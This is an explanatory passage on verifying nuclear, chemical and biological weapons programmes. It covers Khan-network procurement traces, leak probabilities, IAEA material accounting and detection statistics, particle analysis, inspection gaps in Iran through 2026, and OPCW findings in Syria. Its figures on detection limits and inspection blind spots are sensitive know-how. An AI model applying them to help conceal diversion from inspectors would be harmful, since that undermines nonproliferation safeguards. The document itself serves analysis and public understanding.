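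Because Khan's customers bought similar equipment from the same suppliers, evidence about one programme led investigators to others. The seizure led to a raid in Johannesburg, where South African officials found a system designed to run 1,000 centrifuges in Libya, according to the Los Angeles Times' *New Branch Found in Nuclear Network*. The IAEA examined P-2 drawings from Iran and concluded that they had the same origin as Libya's. Montgomery argues that the shared designs gave governments warning signs to look for, which helped them tighten export controls and monitor programmes more closely.

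He also thinks Khan's help slowed the customers who received it. They got incomplete plans for a difficult design, without the practical knowledge to make it work. He cites Kemp's estimate that Pakistan took six years to complete its version, while countries that developed simpler centrifuges themselves took two years on average. If that is right, a state that avoids the black market might finish sooner and also leave fewer foreign purchases for analysts to find.

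North Korea has moved toward making its own centrifuge parts. Montgomery thinks it was probably making them by 2009, and Heinonen expects it to rely increasingly on its own industry, even if weaker materials reduce output. A state that makes its own parts may still have to import machine tools and raw materials, or metal powder if it uses 3D printing, but these have many more innocent uses than finished centrifuge parts.

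### Workers, defectors and whistle-blowers

South Africa's weapons programme employed about 1,000 people over its lifetime, though never more than 300 at once, according to the National Research Council. Any of them could have been a source, so the Council expected human sources to be much better at revealing secret production than at revealing a hidden stockpile, which a few people can look after.

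The more workers a programme has, the more likely it is that one of them will expose it. Suppose that each worker has a one in 1,000 chance of doing so in any year, independently of the others. With 300 workers, the chance of at least one leak in a year is 1 − 0.999³⁰⁰, or about 26%, and the chance over ten years is about 95%. With 30 workers, as might be possible in a highly automated plant, the chance falls to about 3% a year and 26% over ten years. The one in 1,000 figure is only an illustration, and the true figure must vary greatly between countries.

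Leaks have exposed parts of several programmes. Mordechai Vanunu, a nuclear technician, publicly described Israel's undeclared weapons work. Senior officials defected from Iraq and North Korea, and people working on the American bomb project during the Second World War passed its secrets to the Soviet Union. But a leak may come late. An Iranian opposition group revealed the enrichment site at Natanz in August 2002, after Iran's centrifuge programme had run in secret for more than 15 years.

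Human sources can also mislead. The CIA argued that Saddam Hussein's personal interest in the aluminium tubes showed their importance, but it had only one report of that interest, from a foreign intelligence service. Even if the report was true, he might simply have been worried about losing another shipment after foreign authorities seized about 2,000 tubes in 2001.

Inspectors can interview workers if the government cooperates. When South Africa disclosed its programme in 1993, it gave the IAEA a list of the people involved and allowed interviews with former managers and staff. The IAEA has also used confidential interviews to investigate possible violations elsewhere.

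The physicist Joseph Rotblat wanted to go further and enlist the public, an idea known as societal verification. In the version the National Research Council describes, each state would make it a crime to work on a banned weapon and would require anyone who knew of such work to report it to an international commission. Whistle-blowers would have guaranteed immunity.

A closed state that intends to cheat can suppress such reports by screening its staff and telling each of them as little as possible. It may also refuse to pass the laws or ignore them once passed, and legal immunity does little to help a worker who cannot safely contact anyone abroad. Societal verification would probably work best in fairly open countries, where a secret programme is already harder to hide. The Council still saw some value in it as a deterrent, since no government can be certain that everyone it has screened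 will stay loyal.

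## Inspecting a site with material accounts and dust samples

A purchase record or a satellite image may lead inspectors to a building, but much of what they can establish inside depends on what the state has already told them. At a declared plant, they start with the operator's material accounts. They also collect dust samples, because an operator who falsifies the accounts would still have to clean every surface in the building to remove the traces.

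### Declaration and design check

The state has to give the IAEA a design description of each nuclear plant and regular accounts of the nuclear material that enters, leaves and stays there. The description covers the plant's layout and planned capacity, the routes that material takes through it, and the operator's methods of measuring that material.

Under the original rule, a state normally had to send this description at least 180 days before the plant first received nuclear material, so it could build most of the plant before reporting it. A revised rule, modified Code 3.1, requires the first details as soon as the state decides to build. Iran stopped applying the revised rule in February 2021, according to the IAEA's *NPT Safeguards Agreement with the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2026). The agency maintains that Iran cannot drop the rule on its own. Iran is the only state with a comprehensive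 agreement and significant nuclear activities that does not apply it.

Inspectors first examine the design on paper, then walk through the plant with the drawings. At a reprocessing plant they start during construction, because radiation will later keep them out of many rooms, and an extra pipe behind the concrete could carry plutonium past the measuring points. They repeat the check throughout the plant's life, sometimes with laser scanners that reveal changes in a room since the last visit.

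### Measuring the material

About once a year, the operator clears the process equipment as far as possible and lists all the nuclear material in the plant. Inspectors count the containers, read the labels and weigh a selection. They use portable detectors to pick up gamma rays from uranium-235 and neutrons from plutonium. For greater accuracy, they send small samples to the IAEA's laboratory at Seibersdorf, near Vienna, where chemists dissolve and analyse them.

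Checking every container would take too long, so inspectors choose some at random. If a store holds N containers and the state has emptied d of them, inspectors who accept a chance β of missing them all need to check roughly this many:

n = N × (1 − β^(1/d))

Suppose a store holds 100 containers, each with 0.8 kg of plutonium. A state that wants 8 kg has to empty ten. For a 95% chance of finding at least one of those ten (β = 0.05), inspectors need to check 26 containers. If each container held 4 kg, the state would need to empty only two, and inspectors would have to check 78. If the state instead took a little from every container, measurement accuracy would matter more than sample size.

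IAEA inspectors are spread thinly. The agency reported more than 3,000 field verifications for 2024, at over 1,300 nuclear facilities and other locations in 190 states, and slightly fewer for 2025, nearly 3,000. The 2024 figures average little more than two verifications per location. Large plants receive more than that, so many smaller sites are probably inspected once a year or less.

### Material unaccounted for

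To check whether anything has gone missing during the year, inspectors calculate the material unaccounted for:

material unaccounted for = starting stock + receipts − shipments − final stock

Suppose a reprocessing plant starts the year with 500 kg of plutonium, receives 8,000 kg in used fuel, ships 7,900 kg and ends the year with 560 kg. That leaves 40 kg unaccounted for, enough for five bombs by the IAEA's measure, but it does not mean that anyone has taken it. Plutonium sticks to pipes and filters, some of it leaves in waste, and every measurement is slightly wrong.

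For planning, the IAEA assumes that measurement error at a reprocessing plant has a standard deviation of 1%. Japan's Rokkasho plant would handle about 8,000 kg of plutonium a year at full capacity, so one standard deviation would be about 80 kg, or ten significant quantities. Measurement error alone could easily account for a shortfall of 40 kg.

Inspectors have to decide how large a shortfall should raise the alarm. If the errors follow a normal distribution and inspectors accept a false alarm rate of 5%, the threshold is 1.645 standard deviations, or 132 kg. A real loss of exactly 132 kg would cross that threshold only half the time, because the error is as likely to hide part of the loss as to exaggerate it. For a 95% chance of detection, the loss has to be another 1.645 standard deviations larger:

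(1.645 + 1.645) × 80 kg ≈ 263 kg

| Plutonium actually missing | Significant quantities | Chance of an alarm |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 5% |
| 8 kg | 1 | 6% |
| 80 kg | 10 | 26% |
| 132 kg | 16 | 50% |
| 263 kg | 33 | 95% |

Losing 8 kg of plutonium, enough for one bomb, hardly changes the odds that the accounts will show a loss. To detect 8 kg as reliably as 263 kg, the plant would have to reduce its accounting error to about 2.4 kg, or 0.03% of the plutonium it handles.

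Large discrepancies occur even at well-inspected plants. In January 2003 Japan reported that its reprocessing plant at Tokai was 206 kg of plutonium short, or about 3% of what the plant had separated since 1977. After reassessing losses to waste and radioactive decay, officials reduced the figure to 59 kg, which is still enough for seven bombs.

Inspectors can detect smaller sudden losses by drawing up the balance every month. The plant in the example handles about 667 kg a month, so a 1% error is 6.7 kg and a loss of 22 kg would be detectable with 95% probability. But twelve tests a year, each with a 5% false alarm rate, give a 46% chance of at least one false alarm. Monthly balances also help much less against slow losses. If an instrument reads slightly high every month, the errors add up, and over the year the uncertainty can return to 80 kg.

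### Seals and cameras

Because the accounts leave so much room for error, inspectors try not to rely on them alone. Once they have measured a container, they can close it with a seal that nobody should be able to open and replace without leaving a mark. The traditional metal seal has a unique pattern of scratches inside its cap. Inspectors photograph the pattern before use and check it against the photograph when the seal comes back to Vienna. Cameras record the doors, cranes and ponds that material would have to pass through.

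Inspectors use seals, cameras and visits to keep an unbroken record of where nuclear material is, which they call continuity of knowledge. As long as the record is continuous, they only have to establish that nobody has opened a container, which is far easier than measuring its contents to the nearest gram. If a seal breaks or a camera loses power, they usually have to measure the material again. Remeasuring is especially difficult for used reactor fuel, which is too radioactive to handle easily, so the IAEA often watches it with two independent systems.

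Seals are less useful at a reprocessing plant, where the plutonium is in solution and constantly moving. Inspectors instead install their own instruments to track the level and density of the liquid in the tanks, so they can notice an unexplained drop long before the annual balance.

### Timely detection at large centrifuge plants

Goldston, Walker and Glaser give a typical large centrifuge plant a capacity of 4 million SWU a year. If it made fuel at 5% and left 0.3% in the tails, it would take in about 6,350 tonnes of natural uranium a year, containing 45 tonnes of uranium-235. The IAEA's planning figure for the error at an enrichment plant is 0.2%, which here comes to 90 kg of uranium-235, more than three significant quantities. The accounts would also not reveal HEU made from uranium the operator never recorded.

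Speed is a further difficulty. Making 25 kg of HEU takes about 5,000 SWU from natural uranium and 1,450 SWU from uranium at 5%. Dividing by the plant's capacity gives the shortest possible times:

| | From natural uranium | From uranium at 5% |
|---|---|---|
| Using the whole plant | 11 hours | 3 hours |
| Using 1% of the plant | 46 days | 13 days |
| Chance that an inspector visits while 1% of the plant is in use, if random visits average one a month | 78% | 35% |

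A plant built to make reactor fuel would need changes before it could make HEU, so the real times would be longer. Even so, an annual inventory is much too slow to meet the IAEA's goal of detecting the diversion of one significant quantity of HEU within a month.

Inspectors therefore make unannounced visits to the centrifuge halls and look for pipes that are not on the drawings. With random visits averaging one a week, the chance of a visit during a 13-day run rises from 35% to 85%. The chance of detection is lower, because an inspector still has to recognise what is going on.

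Instruments can take measurements between inspectors' visits. The IAEA first used an online enrichment monitor at Natanz in 2016. The monitor sits on a pipe and counts the gamma rays from uranium-235, while gauges record the pressure and temperature of the gas. Inspectors use the pressure and temperature to work out how much uranium is in the pipe, and the gamma-ray count to work out how much of it is uranium-235. They get the enrichment level almost continuously, but only for pipes fitted with a monitor.

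### Collecting and analysing dust

Enriching uranium or separating plutonium leaves microscopic particles on floors, ledges and equipment. Inspectors collect them by wiping surfaces with cotton cloths about 10 cm square, then seal each cloth inside two bags. The IAEA prepares the sampling kits in a clean room because a stray particle from an earlier inspection could lead to a false accusation.

The IAEA sends the cloths used to collect dust to its own laboratory and to others in member states. The cloths carry code numbers, so analysts do not know which country a sample came from. Using several laboratories prevents any single government from controlling the result. The IAEA generally keeps some cloths in reserve in case of a dispute.

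The simplest analysis is to dissolve everything on the cloth and measure the average enrichment, but this can hide a particle of highly enriched uranium (HEU). A uranium oxide particle one micrometre across weighs about four trillionths of a gram. If the cloth also carried a millionth of a gram of natural uranium from dust, one such particle of 90% HEU would raise the average by less than a thousandth of a percentage point.

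Analysts therefore measure particles one at a time. They transfer the dust to a small disc and scan it with a beam of charged atoms to find the uranium. Then they aim the beam at a single particle. The beam knocks atoms loose, some of them electrically charged, and a magnet bends the paths of the lighter charged atoms more than those of the heavier ones. Detectors at different positions count each isotope. A particle one micrometre across contains about nine billion uranium atoms, which is enough to count even the rarer isotopes.

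In an older method, analysts cover the dust with a plastic film and put it in a research reactor. Neutrons split some of the uranium-235 atoms, and the fragments leave tracks in the film. A dense cluster of tracks marks a particle that is probably rich in uranium-235. An analyst can then pick out that particle with a fine needle and measure it. This works well for finding a few suspicious particles among thousands of harmless ones, but it takes longer.

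Results from either method typically arrive weeks or months after the visit. Dust samples are therefore of little help in stopping a rapid attempt to build a bomb, though they may well reveal it afterwards.

### What the isotopes reveal

| Measurement | What it indicates |
|---|---|
| Uranium-235 compared with uranium-238 | How far someone has enriched the uranium |
| Uranium-236, which is almost absent in nature | That some of the uranium has been in a reactor |
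| Plutonium-240 compared with plutonium-239 | How long the fuel stayed in the reactor |
| Americium-241 compared with plutonium-241 | How long ago someone last purified the plutonium |

In a plant that makes fuel enriched to 5%, inspectors expect particles ranging from depleted uranium up to about 5% enrichment. Particles well above that level need an explanation. Uranium-236 helps inspectors trace where material came from, because two batches with the same enrichment may contain different amounts of it.

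Plutonium-240 builds up as fuel stays in the reactor, and it makes a bomb harder to design. Weapons programmes therefore remove the fuel early, while plutonium-240 is still below about 7% of the plutonium. In ordinary power reactor fuel, its share is usually above 20%.

The date comes from plutonium-241, half of which decays into americium-241 every 14.3 years. Reprocessing removes the americium, so the clock starts again at zero. If R is the number of americium-241 atoms for each remaining atom of plutonium-241, the time since purification is approximately

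t = (14.3 years ÷ ln 2) × ln(1 + R)

A ratio of 5% means about one year has passed, 10% about two years, and 15% nearly three. The formula assumes that the operator removed all the americium. A sample that mixes plutonium from several campaigns gives a date somewhere between them.

Uranium particles are much harder to date. The most useful clock is the decay of uranium-234 to thorium-230, which is slow because uranium-234 has a half-life of about 245,000 years. In the one-micrometre HEU particle, only about 260 atoms of thorium would form each year. An inspector who finds HEU dust may therefore be unable to tell whether someone made it last year or 20 years ago.

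### North Korea's plutonium

This kind of analysis had its first big success in North Korea. In 1992 the government declared that it had separated plutonium only once, in 1990, obtaining about 90 grams from damaged fuel rods. Inspectors took samples from the reprocessing building at Yongbyon, including wipes from equipment and some of the radioactive waste.

The americium in the samples indicated at least three campaigns, in 1989, 1990 and 1991. The isotopes in the waste also did not match those in the plutonium that North Korea had shown the inspectors, as they should have if both had come from a single campaign. North Korea therefore appeared to have undeclared plutonium, and waste from it that the inspectors had not seen.

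The samples could not show whether the missing plutonium amounted to grams or kilograms. To find out, the IAEA needed to examine more waste, and American satellite images suggested that there was some at two undeclared sites nearby. In 1993, North Korea refused to open these sites to a special inspection, and that March it announced that it would leave the NPT. The quantity of missing plutonium remained in dispute for years.

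### Uranium particles in Iran

In 2003 inspectors found HEU particles at Natanz, although Iran said it had never enriched uranium to such levels. They found more at Kalaye Electric, a Tehran workshop where Iran had tested centrifuges, even though Iran had delayed their access for months and renovated the workshop in the meantime.

Some of the particles were enriched to about 36% and others to about 54%. Iran said they came from contaminated parts it had bought abroad. To test this, the IAEA obtained centrifuge components from Pakistan in 2005 and compared the traces on them with those found in Iran. It concluded that the results tended to support Iran's explanation for most of the HEU. The analysts had correctly identified HEU, but most of it probably came from another country's programme. The finding was still useful because it forced Iran to say more about its purchases from the Khan network.

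In January 2023, inspectors at Fordow, Iran's enrichment plant inside a mountain, took samples containing particles enriched to 83.7%, although the plant was supposed to produce no more than 60%. Iran said the level had fluctuated unintentionally. The IAEA later found Iran's information consistent enough with this explanation to ask no further questions. Inspectors can learn from a few particles that a centrifuge cascade briefly reached a certain enrichment level, but not how much material it produced at that level or whether anyone intended it.

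Dust can also connect a place with nuclear work after the equipment is gone. Grossi told the IAEA board in June 2025 that inspectors had found man-made uranium particles at Varamin, Marivan and Turquzabad, three undeclared locations in Iran they visited in 2019 and 2020. The agency spent the following years asking where the uranium had come from and where it was.

Inspectors finish by deciding whether the accounts, seals and dust samples match what the state has declared. If they don't match, inspectors first ask the operator to explain, which resolves most discrepancies. Others go to the IAEA's 35-member board. On 12 June 2025, the board found that Iran's failure to cooperate over undeclared material and activities put it in non-compliance with its safeguards agreement.

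### What inspectors lost in Iran

On the same day, Iran notified the IAEA of a fourth enrichment plant, at Isfahan. Inspectors arranged to see it on 13 June, but Israel began bombing Iran's nuclear sites that day and the visit never took place. According to the Arms Control Association's *Is There a Way to Rebuild IAEA Safeguards in Iran?*, Iran told the agency that it had "already adopted special measures" to protect its nuclear equipment and materials and would explain them in due time.

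The IAEA stopped all its work in Iran and by the end of June had withdrawn its inspectors. Its knowledge of the uranium stock dates from that moment. The IAEA estimated that on 13 June Iran had these amounts in the form of uranium hexafluoride:

| Enrichment level | Uranium |
|---|---|
| Up to 2% | 2,391.1 kg |
| Up to 5% | 6,024.4 kg |
| Up to 20% | 184.1 kg |
| Up to 60% | 440.9 kg |

Inspectors had verified 432.9 kg of the uranium enriched to 60%. The remaining 8 kg is an estimate based on the plants' operating records. The full amount contains about 265 kg of uranium-235, or between ten and eleven significant quantities. Under the one-month goal, checks on the HEU were overdue by the end of July 2025, and the agency reminded Iran of this at the time.

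Inspectors resumed work at the Bushehr power plant at the end of August, and on 9 September Grossi and Iran's foreign minister agreed in Cairo on procedures for inspecting all declared sites. In October and November inspectors carried out ten inspections or design checks at Bushehr and in Tehran, but none at a bombed site. On 20 November the board adopted a resolution demanding regular reports on Iran's uranium and centrifuges, and Iran declared the Cairo agreement terminated.

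At the end of February 2026, the IAEA's access to Iran's 22 declared facilities looked like this:

| Facilities | Number | Access since June 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Undamaged | 13 | At least one visit to all but an unfinished power plant that contains no nuclear material |
| Damaged, with nuclear material before the strikes | 7 | None |
| Damaged reactor at Khondab, unfinished and without nuclear material | 1 | None |
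| New enrichment plant at Isfahan | 1 | None, and inspectors had never seen it |

The day after that report, the United States and Israel attacked Iran again, and the IAEA suspended its work a second time. Inspectors next entered a facility on 1 June, when they began a three-day visit to Bushehr, according to the IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement and relevant provisions* (2026). Bushehr is the only facility inspected since the February attacks. The Associated Press' *Iran tells UN nuclear agency that monitoring cannot proceed while it is under threat* (2026) says it is the only one inspected since "last June", but the IAEA's reports list visits to a dozen undamaged facilities between the two wars.

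In June 2026 the United States and Iran signed a memorandum on ending the war, and Grossi said inspections would go ahead, as reported in Reuters' *UN Watchdog to Resume Iran Nuclear Inspections* (2026). But Iran insisted that key sites would stay closed until there was a final deal, according to The Jerusalem Post's *IAEA says US-Iran deal gives inspectors access to Iran*. Iran gave inspectors no access to any nuclear facility over the next reporting period, as four Western powers complained in the UK government's *NPT Safeguards Agreement with Iran* (2026).

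On 9 September the board voted to report Iran to the UN Security Council, for the first time in 20 years. Iran rejected the decision as political and unlawful, according to IntelliNews' *IAEA board reports Iran to Security Council* (2026). Inspectors were back at Bushehr three days later. But that reactor runs on Russian fuel enriched to 4.5%, so a visit there gives no information about the HEU.

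### A declared plant that inspectors cannot find

Iran has declared a new plant at Isfahan, the Isfahan Fuel Enrichment Plant (IFEP), but the IAEA still does not know exactly where it is. In its reports of February and June 2026, the agency wrote that it did not know the plant's "precise whereabouts". Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026) quotes a confidential November report that the agency "does not know IFEP's exact location". The agency also did not know whether the plant contained nuclear material.

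The plant was probably in a tunnel complex at Isfahan. Diplomats told Reuters they believed it was there, and the Institute for Science and International Security's *Comprehensive Updated Assessment of Iranian Nuclear Sites* also concluded that Iran had meant to put it there. Iran told the IAEA in February 2026 that the plant had come under military attack. The agency offered to examine the design in Tehran if it could not visit the site, but by November Iran had still not let it see the plans.

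Iran had stored uranium enriched to 20% and 60% in the same tunnels, and Grossi said in March 2026 that a significant amount of the most enriched uranium was probably still there. In satellite images, the agency had seen vehicles regularly visiting the tunnel entrance, as well as activity at Natanz and Fordow, but it could not confirm the purpose of any of this activity without access. The vehicles might have been clearing rubble or moving uranium.

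The gap in what inspectors know about Iran's centrifuges is older. Inspectors lost access to the workshops that make and assemble them in February 2021, so even before the strikes the IAEA did not know how many Iran had. The two gaps are worse together because outsiders would struggle to find a small plant that started with uranium enriched to 60%, and inspectors can no longer rely on noticing a missing container as a sign that such a plant might exist.

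In February 2026, Grossi rejected Iran's argument about the threat of further attack, replying that Iran's obligations did not depend on the removal of perceived threats. The United States, Britain, France and Germany told the board in November that there was no technical obstacle to access, according to Murphy (2026), in *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume at bombed nuclear sites*. By then, the agency had lacked continuity of knowledge of the HEU for about 17 months.

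If inspectors return, they will have to rebuild the record of Iran's nuclear material. Iran would first have to report what it has and where, and inspectors would then have to measure all of it again. Dust samples from the bombed plants may be harder to interpret, because the explosions could have scattered uranium of several enrichment levels. Particles enriched to 60% would prove little, since Iran openly produced such material, but particles near 90% would be a serious matter.

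Wreckage will also complicate the accounts. If a tenth of the 60% enriched uranium could not be recovered, or if Iran merely said so, about 44 kg would be unaccounted for. It would contain about 26 kg of uranium-235, slightly more than one significant quantity. Inspectors would have to judge from indirect evidence, such as damage to the containers and traces in the rubble, whether the uranium was really there.

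## Recognising chemical and biological weapons plants

The tanks, pumps and filters in a chemical or biological plant can make pesticides, medicines or vaccines as well as weapons. Specialists call such equipment dual-use. Inspectors at these plants therefore seldom find evidence as clear as uranium enriched to nearly 90% at an undeclared site, which has very few innocent explanations.

Many legitimate chemical plants could make a chemical weapon, so a plant's capability is a poor guide to its owner's intentions, as the Office of Technology Assessment explained in 1993. An ordinary pesticide plant usually lacks the starting chemicals, equipment and safety procedures for nerve agents, but the Office thought that some multipurpose plants could switch to making them within weeks or months. If inspectors find no sign of weapons production at such a plant, that is therefore weaker evidence about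 its future use than about its past use.

Chemical and biological programmes are also much cheaper than nuclear ones, which leaves fewer purchases to trace. The costs below are the Office's estimates, in 1993 dollars:

| | Nuclear | Chemical | Biological |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cost | $200 million for one bomb a year, made openly; 10 to 50 times more for a larger secret programme | Tens of millions for a substantial arsenal | Possibly under $10 million for a large arsenal |
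| Amount of weapons material that matters | Kilograms, made from tonnes of uranium | Hundreds or thousands of tonnes | A few kilograms |
| Distinctive equipment | A good deal | Some | Almost none |
| Is an unreported plant a violation in itself? | Usually | Only if it makes weapons or handles reportable amounts of listed chemicals | No, because the treaty does not require states to declare plants |

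Chemical inspectors are much better placed than they were in 1993, because the Chemical Weapons Convention now gives them declarations to check and routine access to the declared plants. But chemical manufacturing has spread to more countries, and some firms now use compact reactors that fit in far smaller buildings, so inspectors have more plants to tell apart.

### Evidence inside a chemical plant

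Once inspectors are inside a suspect plant, they can collect several kinds of evidence. The Office of Technology Assessment discussed most of them, and its judgements have held up fairly well:

| Evidence | How strongly it points to weapons | What can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| The agent itself | Very strongly, in most cases | A few agents have civilian uses |
| A set of breakdown products that fits one agent and one way of making it | Strongly | Inspectors may find only part of the set |
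| A single final breakdown product | Weakly | Commercial chemicals can leave the same substance |
| Precursors, the chemicals from which a producer makes the agent | Weakly, unless the amounts do not fit the plant's stated business | Many also go into ordinary products |
| Layout and equipment | Weakly | Civilian plants handle corrosive and poisonous chemicals too |
| Traces of exposure in workers, or in nearby animals and plants | Strongly, as evidence that the agent was present | The agent may have come from somewhere else |

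The exceptions in the top row include phosgene and hydrogen cyanide, which industry uses, and nitrogen mustards, which doctors have used to treat cancer. Chlorine is an even harder case. It was used in an attack on the Syrian town of Douma in 2018, but waterworks worldwide use it to disinfect drinking water, so finding it in a factory does not prove that the factory makes weapons.

To identify an agent, inspectors use a gas chromatograph joined to a mass spectrometer. The chromatograph sends the vaporised sample through a long, thin tube, and the compounds come out at different times because some cling to the tube's lining more than others. The mass spectrometer then breaks up each compound and weighs the charged fragments. Few compounds share both a travel time and a fragment pattern, so an analyst can identify a compound by comparing these with a library of known chemicals.

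A full analysis could also expose a company's trade secrets. The OPCW can set the software to report only matches with its own library, so that inspectors see nothing about the plant's other products, but the software will then miss any agent that is not in the library. The nerve agent used in the English city of Salisbury in 2018 belonged to a family that was not on the convention's lists until members added such agents in 2019.

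For a contested finding, the OPCW sends portions of the sample to at least two laboratories in different countries. It mixes in blanks, which contain no agent, and control samples, which contain a known one. If a laboratory reports an agent in a blank, the inspectors know not to trust its other results.

Agents often disappear before inspectors arrive. In damp soil, the nerve agent sarin breaks down into a compound that has almost no other source. That compound then breaks down more slowly into a simpler one, which some flame retardants also leave behind. Inspectors who come years later may find only the simpler compound and miss the more distinctive one they might have found earlier.

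A set of breakdown products is much stronger evidence of weapons production than a single one. Suppose inspectors find three substances, each of which would turn up at one legitimate plant in ten. If they occurred independently, all three would turn up at only one legitimate plant in a thousand. But a single commercial process may leave two of the three, which would raise the figure to as much as one in a hundred. Analysts therefore need to know what the plant makes legitimately before they can judge how suspicious the set is.

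Inspectors have to take the sample in the right place. The Office of Technology Assessment stressed that this requires considerable access, and that no highly reliable technology could detect production from outside the site. Infrared instruments can now identify some vapours from a few kilometres away, but only if enough vapour escapes, and a plant leaking that much nerve agent would endanger its own workers.

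Inspectors can also check records of precursors. Members of the Chemical Weapons Convention report their production of and trade in listed chemicals, so the OPCW can compare one country's reported exports with another's reported imports. The figures often disagree for innocent reasons, such as different rules for counting mixtures, and these discrepancies can hide a real diversion, as they can in nuclear material accounting.

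Layout is the least dependable evidence for or against a weapons plant. Corrosion-resistant pipes and strong ventilation would suit a nerve agent plant, but also many civilian ones. The Office thought that a government might do without them, accepting more danger to its workers and replacing equipment as it corroded, so their absence means little too.

### Syria's incomplete declaration

Syria joined the Chemical Weapons Convention in September 2013, weeks after rockets filled with sarin had killed an estimated 1,400 people in Ghouta, near Damascus. Bashar al-Assad's government declared its weapons programme, and the OPCW verified the destruction of everything declared but never accepted that the declaration was complete. By May 2026 the agency had raised 26 issues with it and resolved seven, according to the OPCW's *Progress in the Elimination of the Syrian Chemical Weapons Programme* (2026).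 The other 19 involved large quantities of agents and munitions that Syria might never have declared.

Assad fell in December 2024, and the new government invited inspectors to look for the rest. The contrast with the old declaration is already large:

| | Declared under Assad | Found or suspected since his fall |
|---|---|---|
| Locations | 26 | More than 100 others that may have played a part |
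| Production facilities | 27, all since destroyed | At least one more |
| Chemicals | Declared stocks removed from the country in 2014 and destroyed | Warfare agents in buried barrels, and another chemical used to make nerve agents |
| Munitions | Declared ones destroyed | Dozens of undeclared bombs and rockets |

Some of the early evidence came from chemical samples. In October 2025 the UK government's *Statement to the 110th session of the Executive Council of the OPCW* referred to evidence of a highly toxic nerve agent at an undeclared site. The OPCW also reports that samples inspectors took from decaying barrels in August 2025 contained a warfare agent and its breakdown product. Four more samples, taken in January 2026, revealed a second agent. Finding an agent together with its breakdown product is about the strongest chemical evidence possible, but residue in a barrel does not show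 where or when the agent was made.

Interviews with former Syrian weapons experts also supported the OPCW's view that Assad's government had hidden part of its chemical weapons programme, according to the OPCW's *Progress in the Implementation of Decision C-SS-4/DEC.3* (2026). By June 2026 the new government had arranged 32 visits and handed over more than 60,000 pages of documents, as Global Issues' *Undeclared chemical weapons found in Syria* (2026) reported.

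The biggest discovery came in May 2026, when a team visited several undeclared sites near the northern coast and in central Syria. It found dozens of bombs and rockets, along with chemicals and equipment. Some of the rockets were of the type used at Ghouta. Syria then made a new declaration, which covered "one additional chemical weapons production facility", two storage sites, empty munitions and a newly discovered chemical used to make nerve agents, according to Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's head of disarmament, quoted in Al-Monitor's *Syria begins destroying Assad-era chemical weapons* (2026). Rudaw, a Kurdish news outlet, refers to several production facilities in its account of the same briefing, but Al-Monitor quotes her directly.

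In August the OPCW verified the destruction of 42 aerial bombs, its first such work in Syria since 2014. The bombs were in the convention's category for unfilled munitions and other equipment. An empty chemical bomb is less ambiguous than a chemical reactor because it has no civilian use, but inspectors cannot tell from it how much agent the programme made. *OPCW commends Syria's cooperation in destroying chemical weapons from ousted regime* (Ibrahim, 2026) reports that in early November inspectors identified what they believe is equipment for producing or using chemical weapons.

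The search is far from finished. Between March 2025 and late May 2026, the OPCW's teams visited just over 20 locations and judged that Syria might have to declare at least four of them. At that pace, visiting 100 locations would take about six years. War in the region forced the teams to leave in March 2026. The Syrian army opened an investigation after 75 undeclared cylinders disappeared from a site near Aleppo that Syria had already reported to the agency. According to *New Chemical Weapons Cache Uncovered in Syria* (Flatoff, 2026), Mohamad Katoub, Syria's ambassador to the OPCW, does not expect the declaration ever to be completely accurate, partly because of Israeli air strikes.

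Governments interpreted the findings differently. France told the UN Security Council in June that the findings were only beginning to reveal the hidden programme, while Russia complained that the OPCW was assigning blame too quickly. The OPCW's members were satisfied enough with Syria's cooperation to restore its voting rights in July, according to Euronews' *Global chemical weapons watchdog reinstates Syria’s voting rights* (2026). Russia's complaint is about who was responsible for the weapons and does not explain why so much was missing from the 2013 declaration.

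OPCW inspectors were right for more than a decade that Syria's declaration had gaps, but they could not find the missing weapons. They had sampling equipment and good laboratories, but until Assad fell in December 2024 they lacked a government willing to open sites, hand over archives and let former weapons scientists talk. A verifier facing a hostile government should expect to do about as well, establishing that a declaration is false without learning what it leaves out.

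### Why biological plants are harder still

Biological weapons spread disease or poison people with toxins made by living things. The Office of Technology Assessment's *Technical Aspects of Biological Weapon Proliferation* gives several reasons why they are harder to verify than chemical weapons. Microbes multiply inside their victims, so a few kilograms of the most dangerous ones could cause as many casualties as hundreds of tonnes of a chemical agent. They also multiply quickly in a tank, so a small plant could make a significant quantity within days. Nearly all the equipment and materials are also used to make vaccines, medicines or food.

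Research is especially hard to judge. A laboratory developing a vaccine needs the dangerous microbe and many of the techniques used to develop a weapon, and the treaty allows defensive work. The Office thought excessive secrecy might indicate bad intentions. Secrecy is common in the drug industry, though, so it is a better clue in a government laboratory than in a company.

The microbes a plant grows are less ambiguous evidence of its purpose than its fermentation tanks. Several hundred microbes cause disease in people, but weapons programmes have seriously considered only about 30 of them, and in 1993 few places had a legitimate reason to grow any of those 30 in quantity. Finding anthrax bacteria growing at a plant that claimed to make yeast would therefore be strong grounds for suspicion.

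Genetic sequencing has made traces of a microbe more informative, because a laboratory can now read the entire genome from a small sample and compare it with known strains. American investigators used genetic differences to link the anthrax in letters posted in 2001 to a flask in a US Army laboratory. But the National Research Council reviewed the case in 2011 and found that the science alone could not establish where the anthrax had come from. Inspectors can also easily find anthrax that has nothing to do with weapons, since it occurs naturally in soil in much of the world, or find no trace of it where it was produced, since factories routinely sterilise their tanks between batches.

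False alarms have also become much more likely since 1993. The Office was somewhat reassured then by the small size of the biotechnology industry, because few legitimate plants could be mistaken for a weapons plant. Many countries now have large drug, vaccine and enzyme industries.

The Office concluded that a biological programme would be hard to find with satellites and other remote sensors, and that analysts would have to combine many sources, especially agents and defectors. Such sources can be badly wrong, as the false reports of Iraqi mobile laboratories before the 2003 war showed. Iraq's purchases led to the discovery of its real biological plant.

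### Al Hakam and the growth medium

Al Hakam, in the desert about 55 km south-west of Baghdad, was Iraq's main biological weapons plant. Iraq began building it in 1988. Allied aircraft did not attack it during the 1991 Gulf War because their governments did not know what it was. After the war, the UN Security Council set up a special commission, UNSCOM, to find and destroy Iraq's banned weapons. UNSCOM inspectors visited Al Hakam that same year, and Iraq told them that the plant made animal feed. The equipment was suitable for that. The remote site and heavy security seemed odd for a feed factory, but they did not prove that the plant made weapons.

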